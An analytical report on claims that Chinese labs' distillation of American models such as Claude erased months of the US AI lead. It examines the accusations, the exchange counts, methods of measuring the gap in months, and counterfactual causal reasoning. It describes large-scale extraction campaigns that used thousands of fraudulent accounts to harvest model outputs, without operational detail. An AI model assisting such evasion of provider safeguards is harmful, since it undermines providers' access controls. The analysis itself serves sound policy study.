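# What It Means to Say That Distillation Erased Months of an AI Lead

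## The claim and the words it uses

Distillation, in current usage, means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do it with their own models, usually to get a small, cheap model that behaves like a large, expensive one. Since early 2025, American companies and officials have accused Chinese laboratories of distilling other companies' models by sending millions of questions to systems such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude and training on the answers. The accusers usually add that this has reduced the United States' lead in AI.

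The second claim is much harder to check than the first. A company can look for extraction in its own server logs, but to find out how much the extraction shortened the lead, someone has to compare the Chinese models that exist with the models the same laboratories would have built without the American outputs, and nobody has seen those.

In this report, the leader is the lab or country with the most capable model, and the follower is the one trying to match it. The teacher is the model that supplies the outputs, and the student is the model that trains on them. Frontier outputs are the answers, reasoning, tool-use records and grades that come from the strongest closed models and that another lab uses in its own training.

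### How a model gets trained

Models are trained in stages, and another model's outputs can be used as training data at any of them. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous amount of text, including much of the public internet, and learns to predict the next token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. This gives it broad knowledge and a general command of language, but not much ability to carry out tasks on request.

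Post-training supplies that ability. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, identifies two post-training techniques as the most important for distillation. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect high-quality solutions to problems and train the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), they give the model difficult problems and a way of checking the answers. The model makes many attempts, which may include web searches or running code, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to the successful ones. RLVR doesn't need worked solutions, but it does need a model that already succeeds some of the time. Better SFT data therefore also helps during RLVR, because the model solves more problems and has more successes to learn from.

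All of this uses compute, meaning the arithmetic a lab can perform and, by extension, the chips that perform it. Labs use compute for final training runs, failed experiments and generating training data. American export controls limit China's access to the most advanced chips, so arguments about distillation tend to become arguments about compute.

### Two senses of distillation

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave "distillation" its technical sense in 2015. A classifier given a photograph of a cat produces a probability for every label, perhaps 0.90 for cat, 0.09 for lynx and 0.0001 for bus. The small numbers carry information too, because they show that a cat looks more like a lynx than a bus. In knowledge distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's whole list of probabilities. If the teacher gives label i the probability pᵢ and the student gives it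 qᵢ, training minimises −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, which is smallest when the two lists agree. For a language model, the labels are all the tokens that could come next, so the teacher provides tens of thousands of numbers at every position in the text.

Companies that sell access to closed models give customers text, not the full list of probabilities for each possible next word. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI makes this point in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay he wrote in answer to Anthropic's first public accusations. He concludes that "synthetic data" would be a better name for what people now call distillation. The student model is trained only on the words the teacher model produced, without the probabilities of the alternatives. Each word is therefore a noisy substitute for the full list, although the average over enough samples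 moves the student in the same direction. Unless otherwise noted, distillation from here on means this looser practice of training on text from a rival's model without access to its weights or internal probabilities.

Even the looser sense covers several activities, of which CNAS lists four: having the stronger model write new tasks and data, getting it to spell out its chain of thought (the step-by-step working behind an answer), using it to clean a dataset, and using it to grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. A student that gets only grades never sees the teacher's text, but it still learns from the teacher's judgments of quality. According to American agencies, Chinese engineers have also used Claude to write and review their own software. This falls outside the definition because no model trains on Claude's output. Cutting off access to Claude would end this use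 too, though, so estimates of what a cut-off would achieve can include it without making that clear.

### What the accusers claim

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, made an early version of the charge in 2025, after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a model that could compete with American ones at a fraction of the cost. He said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had "distilled the knowledge out of OpenAI's models" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2026). In February 2026, OpenAI wrote to members of the House China Select Committee about "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" (Defense One, 2026). Sacks and OpenAI both accused DeepSeek of distillation, but in these statements neither said how far behind DeepSeek would otherwise have been.

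Anthropic added a claim about time to the argument on 23 February 2026, when it published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of running large distillation campaigns against Claude, which it does not sell in China. It wrote that distillation lets competitors acquire powerful capabilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost" of independent development, and that these labs' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models".

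"Fraction" is vague, since it could mean nine tenths or one tenth, but "independently" is the larger difficulty because it can mean at least three things. A lab might avoid training on Claude's output but still use GPT's. It might avoid every closed American model and train on the output of open-weight ones, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run. Or it might use no other model's output at all, which would be unusual, since American developers also rely on synthetic data, as Lambert's own institute did for its open model Olmo 3. The advantage of distillation is different in each case, and Anthropic did not indicate which one it meant.

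On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, took up the charge in a memorandum to federal agency heads. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the memorandum described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by mostly China-based actors. Kratsios focused more on capabilities and cost than on time. According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*, he argued that distillation lets foreign actors release products that seem comparable on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. This is a narrower claim than saying they have caught up, because a model can match a rival on chosen tests and trail it elsewhere.

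The only range of months regularly cited in this debate comes from Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper of 14 May. The paper argues that Chinese labs have stayed close to the frontier through talent, loopholes in the export controls and distillation. It says that if the United States and its allies acted on both the loopholes and the distillation, it "may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead". It puts the American lead at the time of writing at "at least several months".

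Subtracting one figure from the other does not show how much of the lead was lost to distillation. The 12 to 24 months belong to a scenario set in 2028, in which American compute has kept growing and Washington has also tightened controls on chipmaking equipment. The figure covers smuggled chips and rented foreign data centres as well as distillation. The effects of compute and distillation are also not independent. As Anthropic pointed out, a lab needs a minimum of compute to distill effectively, so a lab with fewer chips also gains less from distillation.

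To illustrate the interaction with invented numbers, suppose the follower is 6 months behind. Closing the chip loopholes alone would put it 14 months behind, ending distillation alone would put it 10 months behind, and doing both would put it 16 months behind. Distillation then shortens the gap by 4 months if the follower keeps its chips and by 2 months if it loses them. Both figures are correct, and neither can be calculated from the combined figure of 16 alone.

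CNAS published its paper on 2 June, and its wording is the most careful of the group. It writes that by using American outputs at each stage of training, Chinese developers "can make faster and larger capability gains than they would independently". The word "independently" appears again here. In the same passage, CNAS notes that once one Chinese developer has absorbed the gains, others can distill from that developer's model, a complication that Anthropic's February post leaves out. A Chinese lab that never sent a prompt to Claude may therefore have benefited from it indirectly, and a lab that lost access to Claude could still distill from other Chinese labs' models that had already learned from it.

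Later in June, Anthropic wrote to two senators about a further campaign, which it attributed to Alibaba, the maker of the Qwen models. According to Reuters' account of the letter, cited by Chen and Zhang (2026) in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Anthropic claimed that distillation helps speed China towards the level of Mythos Preview, a model then available only to selected partners. In September, the federal agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They described distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and wrote that the companies "see significantly shorter AI development timelines". They did not specify what the timelines are shorter than.

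None of these statements gives a number of months for distillation alone. Anthropic's two papers give no such figure, and the agencies said only "significantly". EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the September disclosures do not quantify the role of distillation in China's wider AI sector.

CNAS at least explained why the gain is hard to measure. Measuring it directly would mean training a Chinese model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders don't have the starting model, the lab's own data or the distilled data, and the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. This proposed experiment is also the only place in the debate where anyone spells out the counterfactual. It is an odd one, because the second model trains on less data and nothing replaces what is missing, whereas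 a real lab that lost access to Claude would presumably look for something else to train on.

CNAS inferred that distillation was helping the labs rather than measuring its effect. It argued that these are capable firms in a highly competitive market, so if distillation were not helping them, using it "would be a remarkable strategic error". That seems right, but it supports only the view that the labs expected to gain more than they spent. Buying text from a rival costs little compared with building a data operation, so a firm could sensibly do it to gain two weeks as well as to gain a year.

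### What the doubters claim

Lambert accepts much of the accusers' case. In Interconnects he calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged," meaning that a lab without a full training pipeline for some skill can get a massive boost by distilling from whichever model is best at it. He says this can "definitely" help the lab catch up faster. But he would not call distillation a crucial factor in what Chinese labs achieve in post-training, and especially not one that will be easy to express as a time gap.

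His main technical reason is that in RLVR, a form of reinforcement learning, the student learns from its own attempts, and producing those attempts takes most of the compute. A teacher can supply the tasks and grade the results, but it cannot make the attempts for the student. As labs shift more of their training to reinforcement learning, purchased text can replace a smaller share of the work. CNAS would answer that a better-prepared student succeeds more often and a better grader gives clearer signals. Both arguments can be right, and the net effect depends on how well the follower could have prepared the student and graded its attempts without the teacher.

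The Chinese rebuttal questions the accusers' motives. Chen and Zhang report that Tian Feng, a former dean of the research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the state-run Global Times that distillation is a standard industry technique and that the accusations amount to kicking away the ladder. The fact that a technique is common is little evidence of how much a particular lab gained from a particular teacher. But it matters for the comparison world, because if everyone distills from someone, a follower without American outputs would most likely have distilled from another source.

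Both the doubters and the accusers have said little about what would happen without distillation. Lambert thinks the gap would be roughly similar in size and Anthropic thinks it would be materially wider, but neither describes in any detail what the follower would do after losing access.

### Why the volumes do not settle it

The accusers do have counts. Anthropic's February total was over 16 million exchanges (an exchange is roughly a prompt and its reply) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the name most Americans know, for over 150,000. The June letter added 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between April and June, a figure repeated in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. Anthropic later attributed over 151 million to Alibaba for May to July, according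 to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The two Alibaba periods overlap, so adding the figures together could count some exchanges twice.

Lambert converted the February count into tokens. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and arrived at 150 to 400 billion for Moonshot and MiniMax together. For comparison, the SFT dataset for Olmo 3 had about 20 billion tokens. CNAS used the same 150 to 400 billion range for all three labs and compared it with the SFT dataset of DeepSeek's R1 model, which the research group Epoch AI puts at 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS wrote that even divided among the three labs, the volume would exceed that dataset "by orders of magnitude". An equal split gives each lab 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times the R1 dataset, which is nearer to one order of magnitude. But the split was not equal.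 At Lambert's rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.5 and 4 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset, and Lambert expected the effect on DeepSeek's next model to be negligible.

A better count of exchanges would still not measure how much the student gained. Much of the traffic is processing, in which the teacher reads and rewrites many tokens to produce a few good ones for the training set. Equal numbers of exchanges can also yield very different amounts of text, from a single grade to a chain of thought that runs for pages. More data brings diminishing returns and can even do harm. Lambert notes that researchers have often seen a particular teacher's outputs make a student unexpectedly worse, and he regards getting them to work as a research problem in itself. The counts also understate the total traffic, since they include only the campaigns that the companies detected and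 chose to disclose.

The value of an exchange also depends on what else was available at the time. Lambert thought Claude was worth distilling from in early 2026 because no other model quite matched its ability to work through long tasks with tools, and he expected that advantage to fade within months. For mathematics, there were already plenty of good models to distill from. A million exchanges could therefore have saved a lab a good deal of work in one subject and almost none in another, and the server logs would look similar in both cases.

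### Three things "lead erased" can measure

The observed gap is how many months the follower trails the leader. The counterfactual gap is how many months it would have trailed without frontier outputs. The lead erased, measured in time, is the counterfactual gap minus the observed gap. People also use the phrase for savings in compute or research effort. The compute saving is how much more compute the follower would have needed to build an equally good model without the outputs. The research saving is the staff time and experiments it would have needed to work out for itself what it learned from the teacher's answers. A saving of one kind need not appear as a saving of another, because a lab can choose how to use it. If a follower uses a rival's outputs to halve the compute it needs but still releases its model on the day it had always planned, the lead erased is a factor of two in compute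 and zero in months.

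## How a lead is counted in months

Of the two gaps that define the lead erased, only the observed gap leaves any data, and even that gap has no single value. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model might have erased a lead that policymakers had put at six to 12 months. Other analysts placed it about six weeks behind, five months behind, or, on one mathematics test, more than seven months behind. The analysts mostly agreed about the model but counted the gap in different ways.

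### Looking back and looking forward

The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 distinguishes two gaps that people often confuse in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current capability. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability. If L(t) and F(t) are the capabilities of the leader and follower at time t, the backward-looking gap is the b that solves L(t − b) = F(t), and the forward-looking gap is the f that solves F(t + f) = L(t).

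Suppose the leader stands at 160 on some scale and has been gaining 2 points a month, while the follower stands at 150 and gains 1 point a month. The leader reached 150 five months ago, so the backward-looking gap is 5 months. The follower needs ten more months to reach 160, so the forward-looking gap is 10 months. Both gaps describe the same ten-point difference on the same day, and they would be equal only if the leader and follower improved at the same pace. Neither is the time until the follower catches up, because in ten months the leader, at its old pace, will be at 180.

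A gap quoted without further explanation is usually the backward-looking one, because it needs only past data, whereas the forward-looking one needs a forecast of the follower's progress. Once the follower has caught up, past data also shows how long that took. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2. It concludes that the catch-up time halves with each generation of models. The fall from 8.5 to 4.8 months is close to a halving, but the fall from 8.5 to 6 is not.

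### Putting models on one scale

Dating the moment when two models were equal requires a measure that stays useful as models improve. A single benchmark stops separating good models once they all score 98% on it. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index uses 41 benchmarks, linked by models that were tested on several of them.

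The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model m has a capability, C. Each benchmark b has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score of the model on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope sets how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates two models near 145 much more sharply, but it is little use for comparing models far above or below that level, which all score near 100% or near zero.

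Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best account for the recorded scores. The fit doesn't use release dates, training compute or nationality. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and gives every other model a score with a 90% interval. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, scores are meaningful only when compared between models. When the index launched, a 5-point difference corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, as measured by the evaluator METR.

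A forum post, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects that the spacing of ECI points comes from the modelling assumptions. It compares ECI to IQ, where a step from 85 to 100 need not be the same amount of intelligence as a step from 115 to 130. This objection matters more for leads measured in points than for leads measured in months. Finding when the leader passed the follower's level requires only the order of the scores, which stretching the scale does not change. Interpolation and trend lines, however, do depend on the spacing.

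### Reading a gap when models arrive in steps

Labs release models every few weeks or months, so a real capability curve rises in steps, and the follower's score usually falls between two of the leader's steps. Epoch AI's score table puts Kimi K3 at 157.33. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3 Codex, at 156.22, on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, at 158.55, on 5 March. There are four ways to turn this into a number of months.

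The lead is 4.4 months if counted from the nearest stronger model, GPT-5.4 Pro, and 5.3 months if counted from the nearest weaker one, GPT-5.3 Codex. A straight line between those two models' scores reaches Kimi K3's score of 157.33 in mid-February, which gives an interpolated lead of about 4.9 months. In July, scaling01 found the same range, 4.37 to 5.29 months, but an interpolated lead of 5.27 months, because Kimi K3's preliminary score of 155.53 was almost level with GPT-5.3 Codex's.

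The remaining method is to fit a line through each country's best models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. scaling01 used this method and got 6.08 months. Because a fitted line smooths out lucky and unlucky releases, it tracks a long trend better but is slow to show a real jump by the follower.

These figures are not accurate to a decimal place. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.74 to 159.70. Interpolating at the two ends gives gaps of 7.3 and 3.8 months, without allowing for any error in the American scores.

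scaling01 also made a forward-looking estimate. Moonshot's fitted slope is 13.8 ECI points a year, and at that pace it would reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which scaling01 estimates at 161, on 23 December 2026. The post gives this as a gap of 8.57 months, with a 90% range of 7.05 to 10.57. But it counts from 7 April, when Anthropic launched Mythos Preview. Counted from the announcement of Kimi K3, which is closer to how the post itself defines the term, the wait is 5.3 months. The line for all Chinese labs together reaches the same level only in March 2027, 11 months after the Mythos Preview launch.

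The slopes also show whether a lab is catching up or falling behind. According to Epoch AI, the frontier as a whole has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, while models without reasoning have risen by 6. Moonshot's slope of 13.8 nearly matches the frontier's. But Moonshot is quickly falling behind Anthropic, whose slope is 25, or 18.1 without Mythos Preview.

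### Averages over time

A backward-looking gap grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), published on 3 December, the machine-learning researcher and author Sebastian Raschka measured this gap using the Progress Index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he counted back from the day its weights became public to the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, which matched its score, on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, though neither model had changed. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model on this index, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December and 177 two days later. The lag at release was 95 days for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek's R1.

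The gap is smallest on the day the follower releases a model and grows until its next release, so the average over all days is higher than the lag at release. A follower that releases a model every three months, and is three months behind each time, has an average gap of four and a half months.

Epoch AI calculates the gap between Chinese and American models for each day, then averages the results. It takes the best Chinese model available that day and measures how long it has been since the leading American model was no better, counting scores within one point as equal. Since 2023 the gap has averaged seven months, ranging from four to 14. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The average includes models up to December 2025, so it does not cover Kimi K3.

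Epoch AI's figure for open-weight models in 2026 is lower, at four months and 8 ECI points, averaged over 1 January to 28 May. This doesn't show that the Chinese gap shrank from seven months to four, because the two figures measure different things. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, but the second figure also counts other countries' open models. Its matching rule is also more generous. Epoch AI resampled its benchmark data many times and treated the open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. When it required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average rose to six months. The right comparison for the four months is Epoch AI's open-weight figure from October 2025, which was three months, so the gap had grown slightly on that series.

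### The choice of tests

Kimi K3 shows how far the choice of tests alone can move the answer.

| Tests | Kimi K3's distance behind |
|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis's set of agentic benchmarks, from Cloutier and colleagues | None: it scored above Claude Fable 5 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from scaling01 | 1.2 to 1.6 months (1.5 interpolated) |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, from Raschka | 3.1 months |
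| Epoch Capabilities Index, from scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, from scaling01 | More than 7 months |

Some of the spread comes from dates. Raschka uses the date the weights were to be published, which Moonshot had scheduled for 11 days after the announcement, while scaling01 uses the announcement date. But their estimates differ by about 50 days, so most of the difference comes from the tests. Agents and short coding problems make up 58% of the weight of the Intelligence Index, according to scaling01, who regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness more than of general capability. The choice of test also affects forecasts. Trend lines on the Intelligence Index show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027, while on ECI the lines never meet.

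Developers choose which tests to publish, and their choices tend to make their models look better. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. The model looked about two months behind the American frontier on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, but on CAISI's suite it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its suite in advance and included private tests. On one of these, PortBench, which tests rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60%, although V4 Pro was ahead, 97% to 92%, on a public set of competition mathematics problems. Epoch AI's results support the longer estimate, since V4 Pro scored just below GPT-5, which had come out eight and a half months earlier.

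Epoch AI notes more generally that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed models do, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones. If so, an index built mainly from public tests understates the gap.

The lag also depends on the subject tested, and can be longer or shorter than the overall figure. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released on 16 June, was similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. On cybersecurity it was similar to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI (2026), agreed about Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, puts that lag at 4.3 months on a set of 70 tests. But on long simulated attacks, AISI found GLM-5.2 closer to Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI's overall estimate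 of the lag is 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 it measured through most of 2025.

In July, Kimi K3 was close to the frontier on general indexes but far behind it on cyber. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it reached step 17, on average, of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tasks that involved writing software exploits, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in 20. A single number for "the gap" averages over differences this large. That is a problem for measuring the effect of distillation, because its benefits are, in Lambert's phrase, "very jagged".

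### Release dates and finished models

All these figures are based on public release dates, because outsiders seldom know when a lab finished a model. The gap between releases equals the gap between completion dates, plus the follower's delay before release, minus the leader's delay. For example, a leader might hold a finished model for four months before releasing it, while a follower holds an equal model for only one. If the follower's release comes five months after the leader's, the follower finished its model eight months after the leader did.

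Delays of that size between training and release do happen. Cloutier and colleagues write that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Assuming that Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, they count 114 days until the release of Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview. Anthropic staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the official launch. Counting from that date would lengthen scaling01's forward-looking estimate for Moonshot from 8.57 months to almost ten. Some of the delay is safety testing, which scaling01 believes American labs do more thoroughly. This might add another month to the real gap.

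Completion dates are better for judging which lab's researchers are ahead. Release dates also matter for distillation, because a follower cannot collect answers from a model it cannot access. A leader that holds a model back for four months delays when a rival can start learning from it.

Models that the leader never releases widely can also distort the measured gap. ECI covers only models with enough public benchmark results, and Epoch AI warns that closed labs do not always release their best. Leaving out such a model shortens the measured backward-looking gap only if the model was the first to reach the follower's level. Mythos Preview did not affect Kimi K3's backward-looking gap, because OpenAI's public models had already passed Kimi K3's level by March, but it made a large difference to the forward-looking gap and to Anthropic's slope. scaling01 argued in July that Kimi K3's apparent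 catch-up was mostly due to OpenAI and Anthropic holding back stronger models because the legal position on releasing them was uncertain. If so, the observed gap can close without the follower making unusual progress.

### Why the curve cannot isolate distillation

A narrowing gap does not by itself show how much distillation contributed. scaling01 looked for the date when Chinese progress sped up "unnaturally" and found that, on the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese labs had been improving faster than American ones since sometime between August and October 2025. scaling01 considers this a weak estimate of when large-scale distillation began, and offers several explanations for the faster progress besides distillation. Following is easier than leading because the leader has shown which direction works. The tests on the index are public, so labs can train towards them. The comparison also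 picked the two fastest-growing Chinese labs, which may simply have been lucky in that period.

A steady gap is not evidence against distillation either. When the frontier's pace rose from 6 points a year to 14, a follower that stayed seven months behind had to more than double its pace. It might have done so through its own research, more chips, published methods or training on a rival's outputs. If it would have fallen ten months behind without those outputs, they erased three months of the lead even though the gap stayed at seven. Heavy reliance on a teacher could even produce a steady gap by itself. Each new American model would give the follower better training data, and the follower would trail by however long it took to collect the data, train on it and release the result.

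The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank that wants to stop distillation, plots the best American and Chinese models on ECI in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (October 2026). The gap falls from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then widens to 9 by November 2025. Beside the chart, SCSP writes that "Convergence does not establish causation" and that benchmark data alone cannot separate China's own progress from gains due to distillation. The timing also gives the accusers little support, because almost all of the narrowing happened before the accusations of 2025, and the gap then tripled during a year in which American companies were complaining about distillation. That does not clear the Chinese labs, because nobody outside them knows when they began training on American outputs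 or how much they used in any given month.

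## What "without distillation" could mean

The lead erased is a subtraction:

lead erased = counterfactual gap − observed gap.

The gaps with and without distillation must be measured on the same scale, with the same counting method and at the same date. Kimi K3 trailed by about 5 months on ECI and about 1.5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, so taking one gap from each index could show 3.5 months of "erased lead" even if no distillation had happened. The number of months erased can also be negative, because training on a teacher's outputs sometimes makes a student worse.

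The formula simplifies for backward-looking gaps. Let F be the follower's actual capability, F′ the capability it would have had without frontier outputs, and T(x) the date when the leader first reached capability x. On day t, the observed gap is t − T(F) and the counterfactual gap is t − T(F′). The counterfactual gap minus the observed gap is T(F) − T(F′), the time the leader took to climb from F′ to F, provided the leader's own history would have been the same. Suppose the outputs added 3.5 ECI points to the follower's model. That gain equals 3 months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, or 7 months at its earlier pace of 6 points a year.

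F′ is the hard part, and neither the accusers nor the doubters describe in any detail what the world without distillation would look like. Wildeford writes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that distillation lets China develop better AI "than would otherwise be possible", but how much better depends on what "otherwise" means.

### One outcome observed, one not

David Lewis, whose 1973 theory is the best-known counterfactual account of causation, described a cause as "something that makes a difference", meaning a difference from what would have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that Lewis counted "if c had not occurred, e would not have occurred" as true if, among the possible worlds without c, those most similar to ours also lack e. On this account, to find F′ one imagines the world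 most like ours in which the lab had no frontier outputs, and measures the lab's model there.

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, put a similar idea into algebra, using a model that Donald Rubin had developed in the 1970s. Each unit u has two potential outcomes, Yₜ(u) if it receives a treatment t and Y꜀(u) if it receives a control c. The causal effect of t on u is Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u). Holland stressed that the effect of a cause is "always relative to another cause", so the difference is undefined until we specify c. Here the unit is a lab, the treatment is training on frontier outputs, and the outcome is the gap in months. The lead erased is the causal effect with its sign reversed, Y꜀(u) − Yₜ(u), because the treatment makes the gap smaller.

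No unit can have both outcomes. For example, a pupil who spends fourth grade on a new arithmetic programme cannot also spend it on the standard one. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference and described two ways around it, both of which depend on assumptions that nobody can test directly.

One way to estimate what would have happened without distillation is to assume that a thing behaves the same way each time, as people do when they flick a light switch on and off to see what it controls. CNAS's proposal to train one Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, relies on this assumption. It would be a good experiment on a training run. But the gap between two countries depends on what their labs did over a year or more, including their failed experiments, hiring and release dates, and nobody can repeat all of that without distillation.

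The other is to compare averages across many units, some treated and some not. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, makes an informal comparison of this kind. He notes that Anthropic counted far fewer exchanges with DeepSeek than with Moonshot or MiniMax, yet DeepSeek's models are among China's most powerful. He offers this as a reason for further study, and it can't support much more than that.

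Such comparisons can mislead because labs choose how much to distill. *Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook by the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins, illustrates the problem with invented data on heart transplants. Of 13 patients who received a transplant, 7 died, and of 7 who did not, 3 died, so transplants seem to raise the risk of death by 26%. But a larger share of the transplant patients were in critical condition to begin with. Within each group, critical and non-critical, transplants make no difference to the risk of death. Similarly, a lab with a weak data operation probably has the most to gain from a rival's answers. The labs that distill most may therefore be ones that would otherwise have been further behind, and a simple comparison would make distillation look less useful than it is. There may also be no lab that shows what happens without distillation, if every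 Chinese lab has trained on some frontier outputs, directly or through another lab's model.

### Why the intervention needs a description

Hernán's 2016 paper "Does Water Kill?" adds details to its title question until it can be answered. Most people would say no if asked only about a swig of fresh water. Hernán specifies that the water comes from London's Broad Street pump during the 1854 cholera outbreak, and that the alternative is water from other pumps. The answer is then yes for many of the people who drank there.

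The textbook gives the example of Zeus, a patient who gains 20 kilograms by the age of 40. If he gains the weight by exercising less, he dies of a heart attack at 49, but if he gains it by eating more, he has no fatal heart attack before 50. The effect of gaining 20 kilograms on Zeus therefore depends on how he gains them. Hernán and Robins advise refining the description until "no meaningful vagueness remains". They would leave out whether a runner circles the park clockwise, but in a study of exercise they would specify how people would otherwise spend the time, such as rehearsing with a band or watching television. Statements about distillation usually lack this kind of detail.

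Lewis's closest possible world, the one that differs least from ours, doesn't clearly settle what "without distillation" means. Moonshot might have left out Claude's answers without replacing them, or it might have trained on some other model's answers instead. Both worlds differ from ours in what went into the training set, and it isn't clear from the idea of similarity which difference is smaller. Robins and Sander Greenland argued in 2000 that well-defined interventions should replace the closest possible world for roughly this reason. They held that a counterfactual about observational data is vague to the extent that the intervention is imprecise.

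Some researchers think this asks too much. In *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* (2016), Jan Vandenbroucke, Alex Broadbent and Neil Pearce object that nobody could then attribute 100,000 deaths a year to obesity, because exercise and liposuction both reduce weight but affect mortality differently. They warn that epidemiologists would end up studying interventions instead of causes. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind structural causal models, argues in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* that causal relations exist whether or not anyone can intervene. In *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, Rhian Daniel and colleagues reply that Vandenbroucke and his co-authors misread the requirement, and that a hypothetical intervention should be specific but need not be feasible.

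That reply suits distillation, since nobody can rerun 2026 without Claude. The objectors are right that "frontier outputs helped Chinese labs" can be true and worth knowing even if nobody describes the intervention. A causal model of Pearl's kind could estimate how many months of the lead distillation erased, but it would need a rule for what a lab trains on when the frontier outputs are missing, and writing that rule means describing the intervention.

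### Four choices

For distillation, the description comes down to four choices.

**Which outputs are removed.** An estimate might remove only the outputs a lab obtained in breach of the provider's terms of service, or it might remove everything that came from a closed model. Sokhansanj distinguishes ordinary breaches of those terms from the use of false identities to get around a block, which may break American computer-fraud law. He also treats some distillation as normal practice, and notes that Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. Suppose a lab trained on 100 billion tokens of closed-model text, of which 40 billion came through fraudulent accounts and 60 billion from collections other people had posted online. Removing the illicit part would leave the lab with more than half its data, and because of diminishing returns the loss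 might have little effect. Removing all of it could set the lab back by months.

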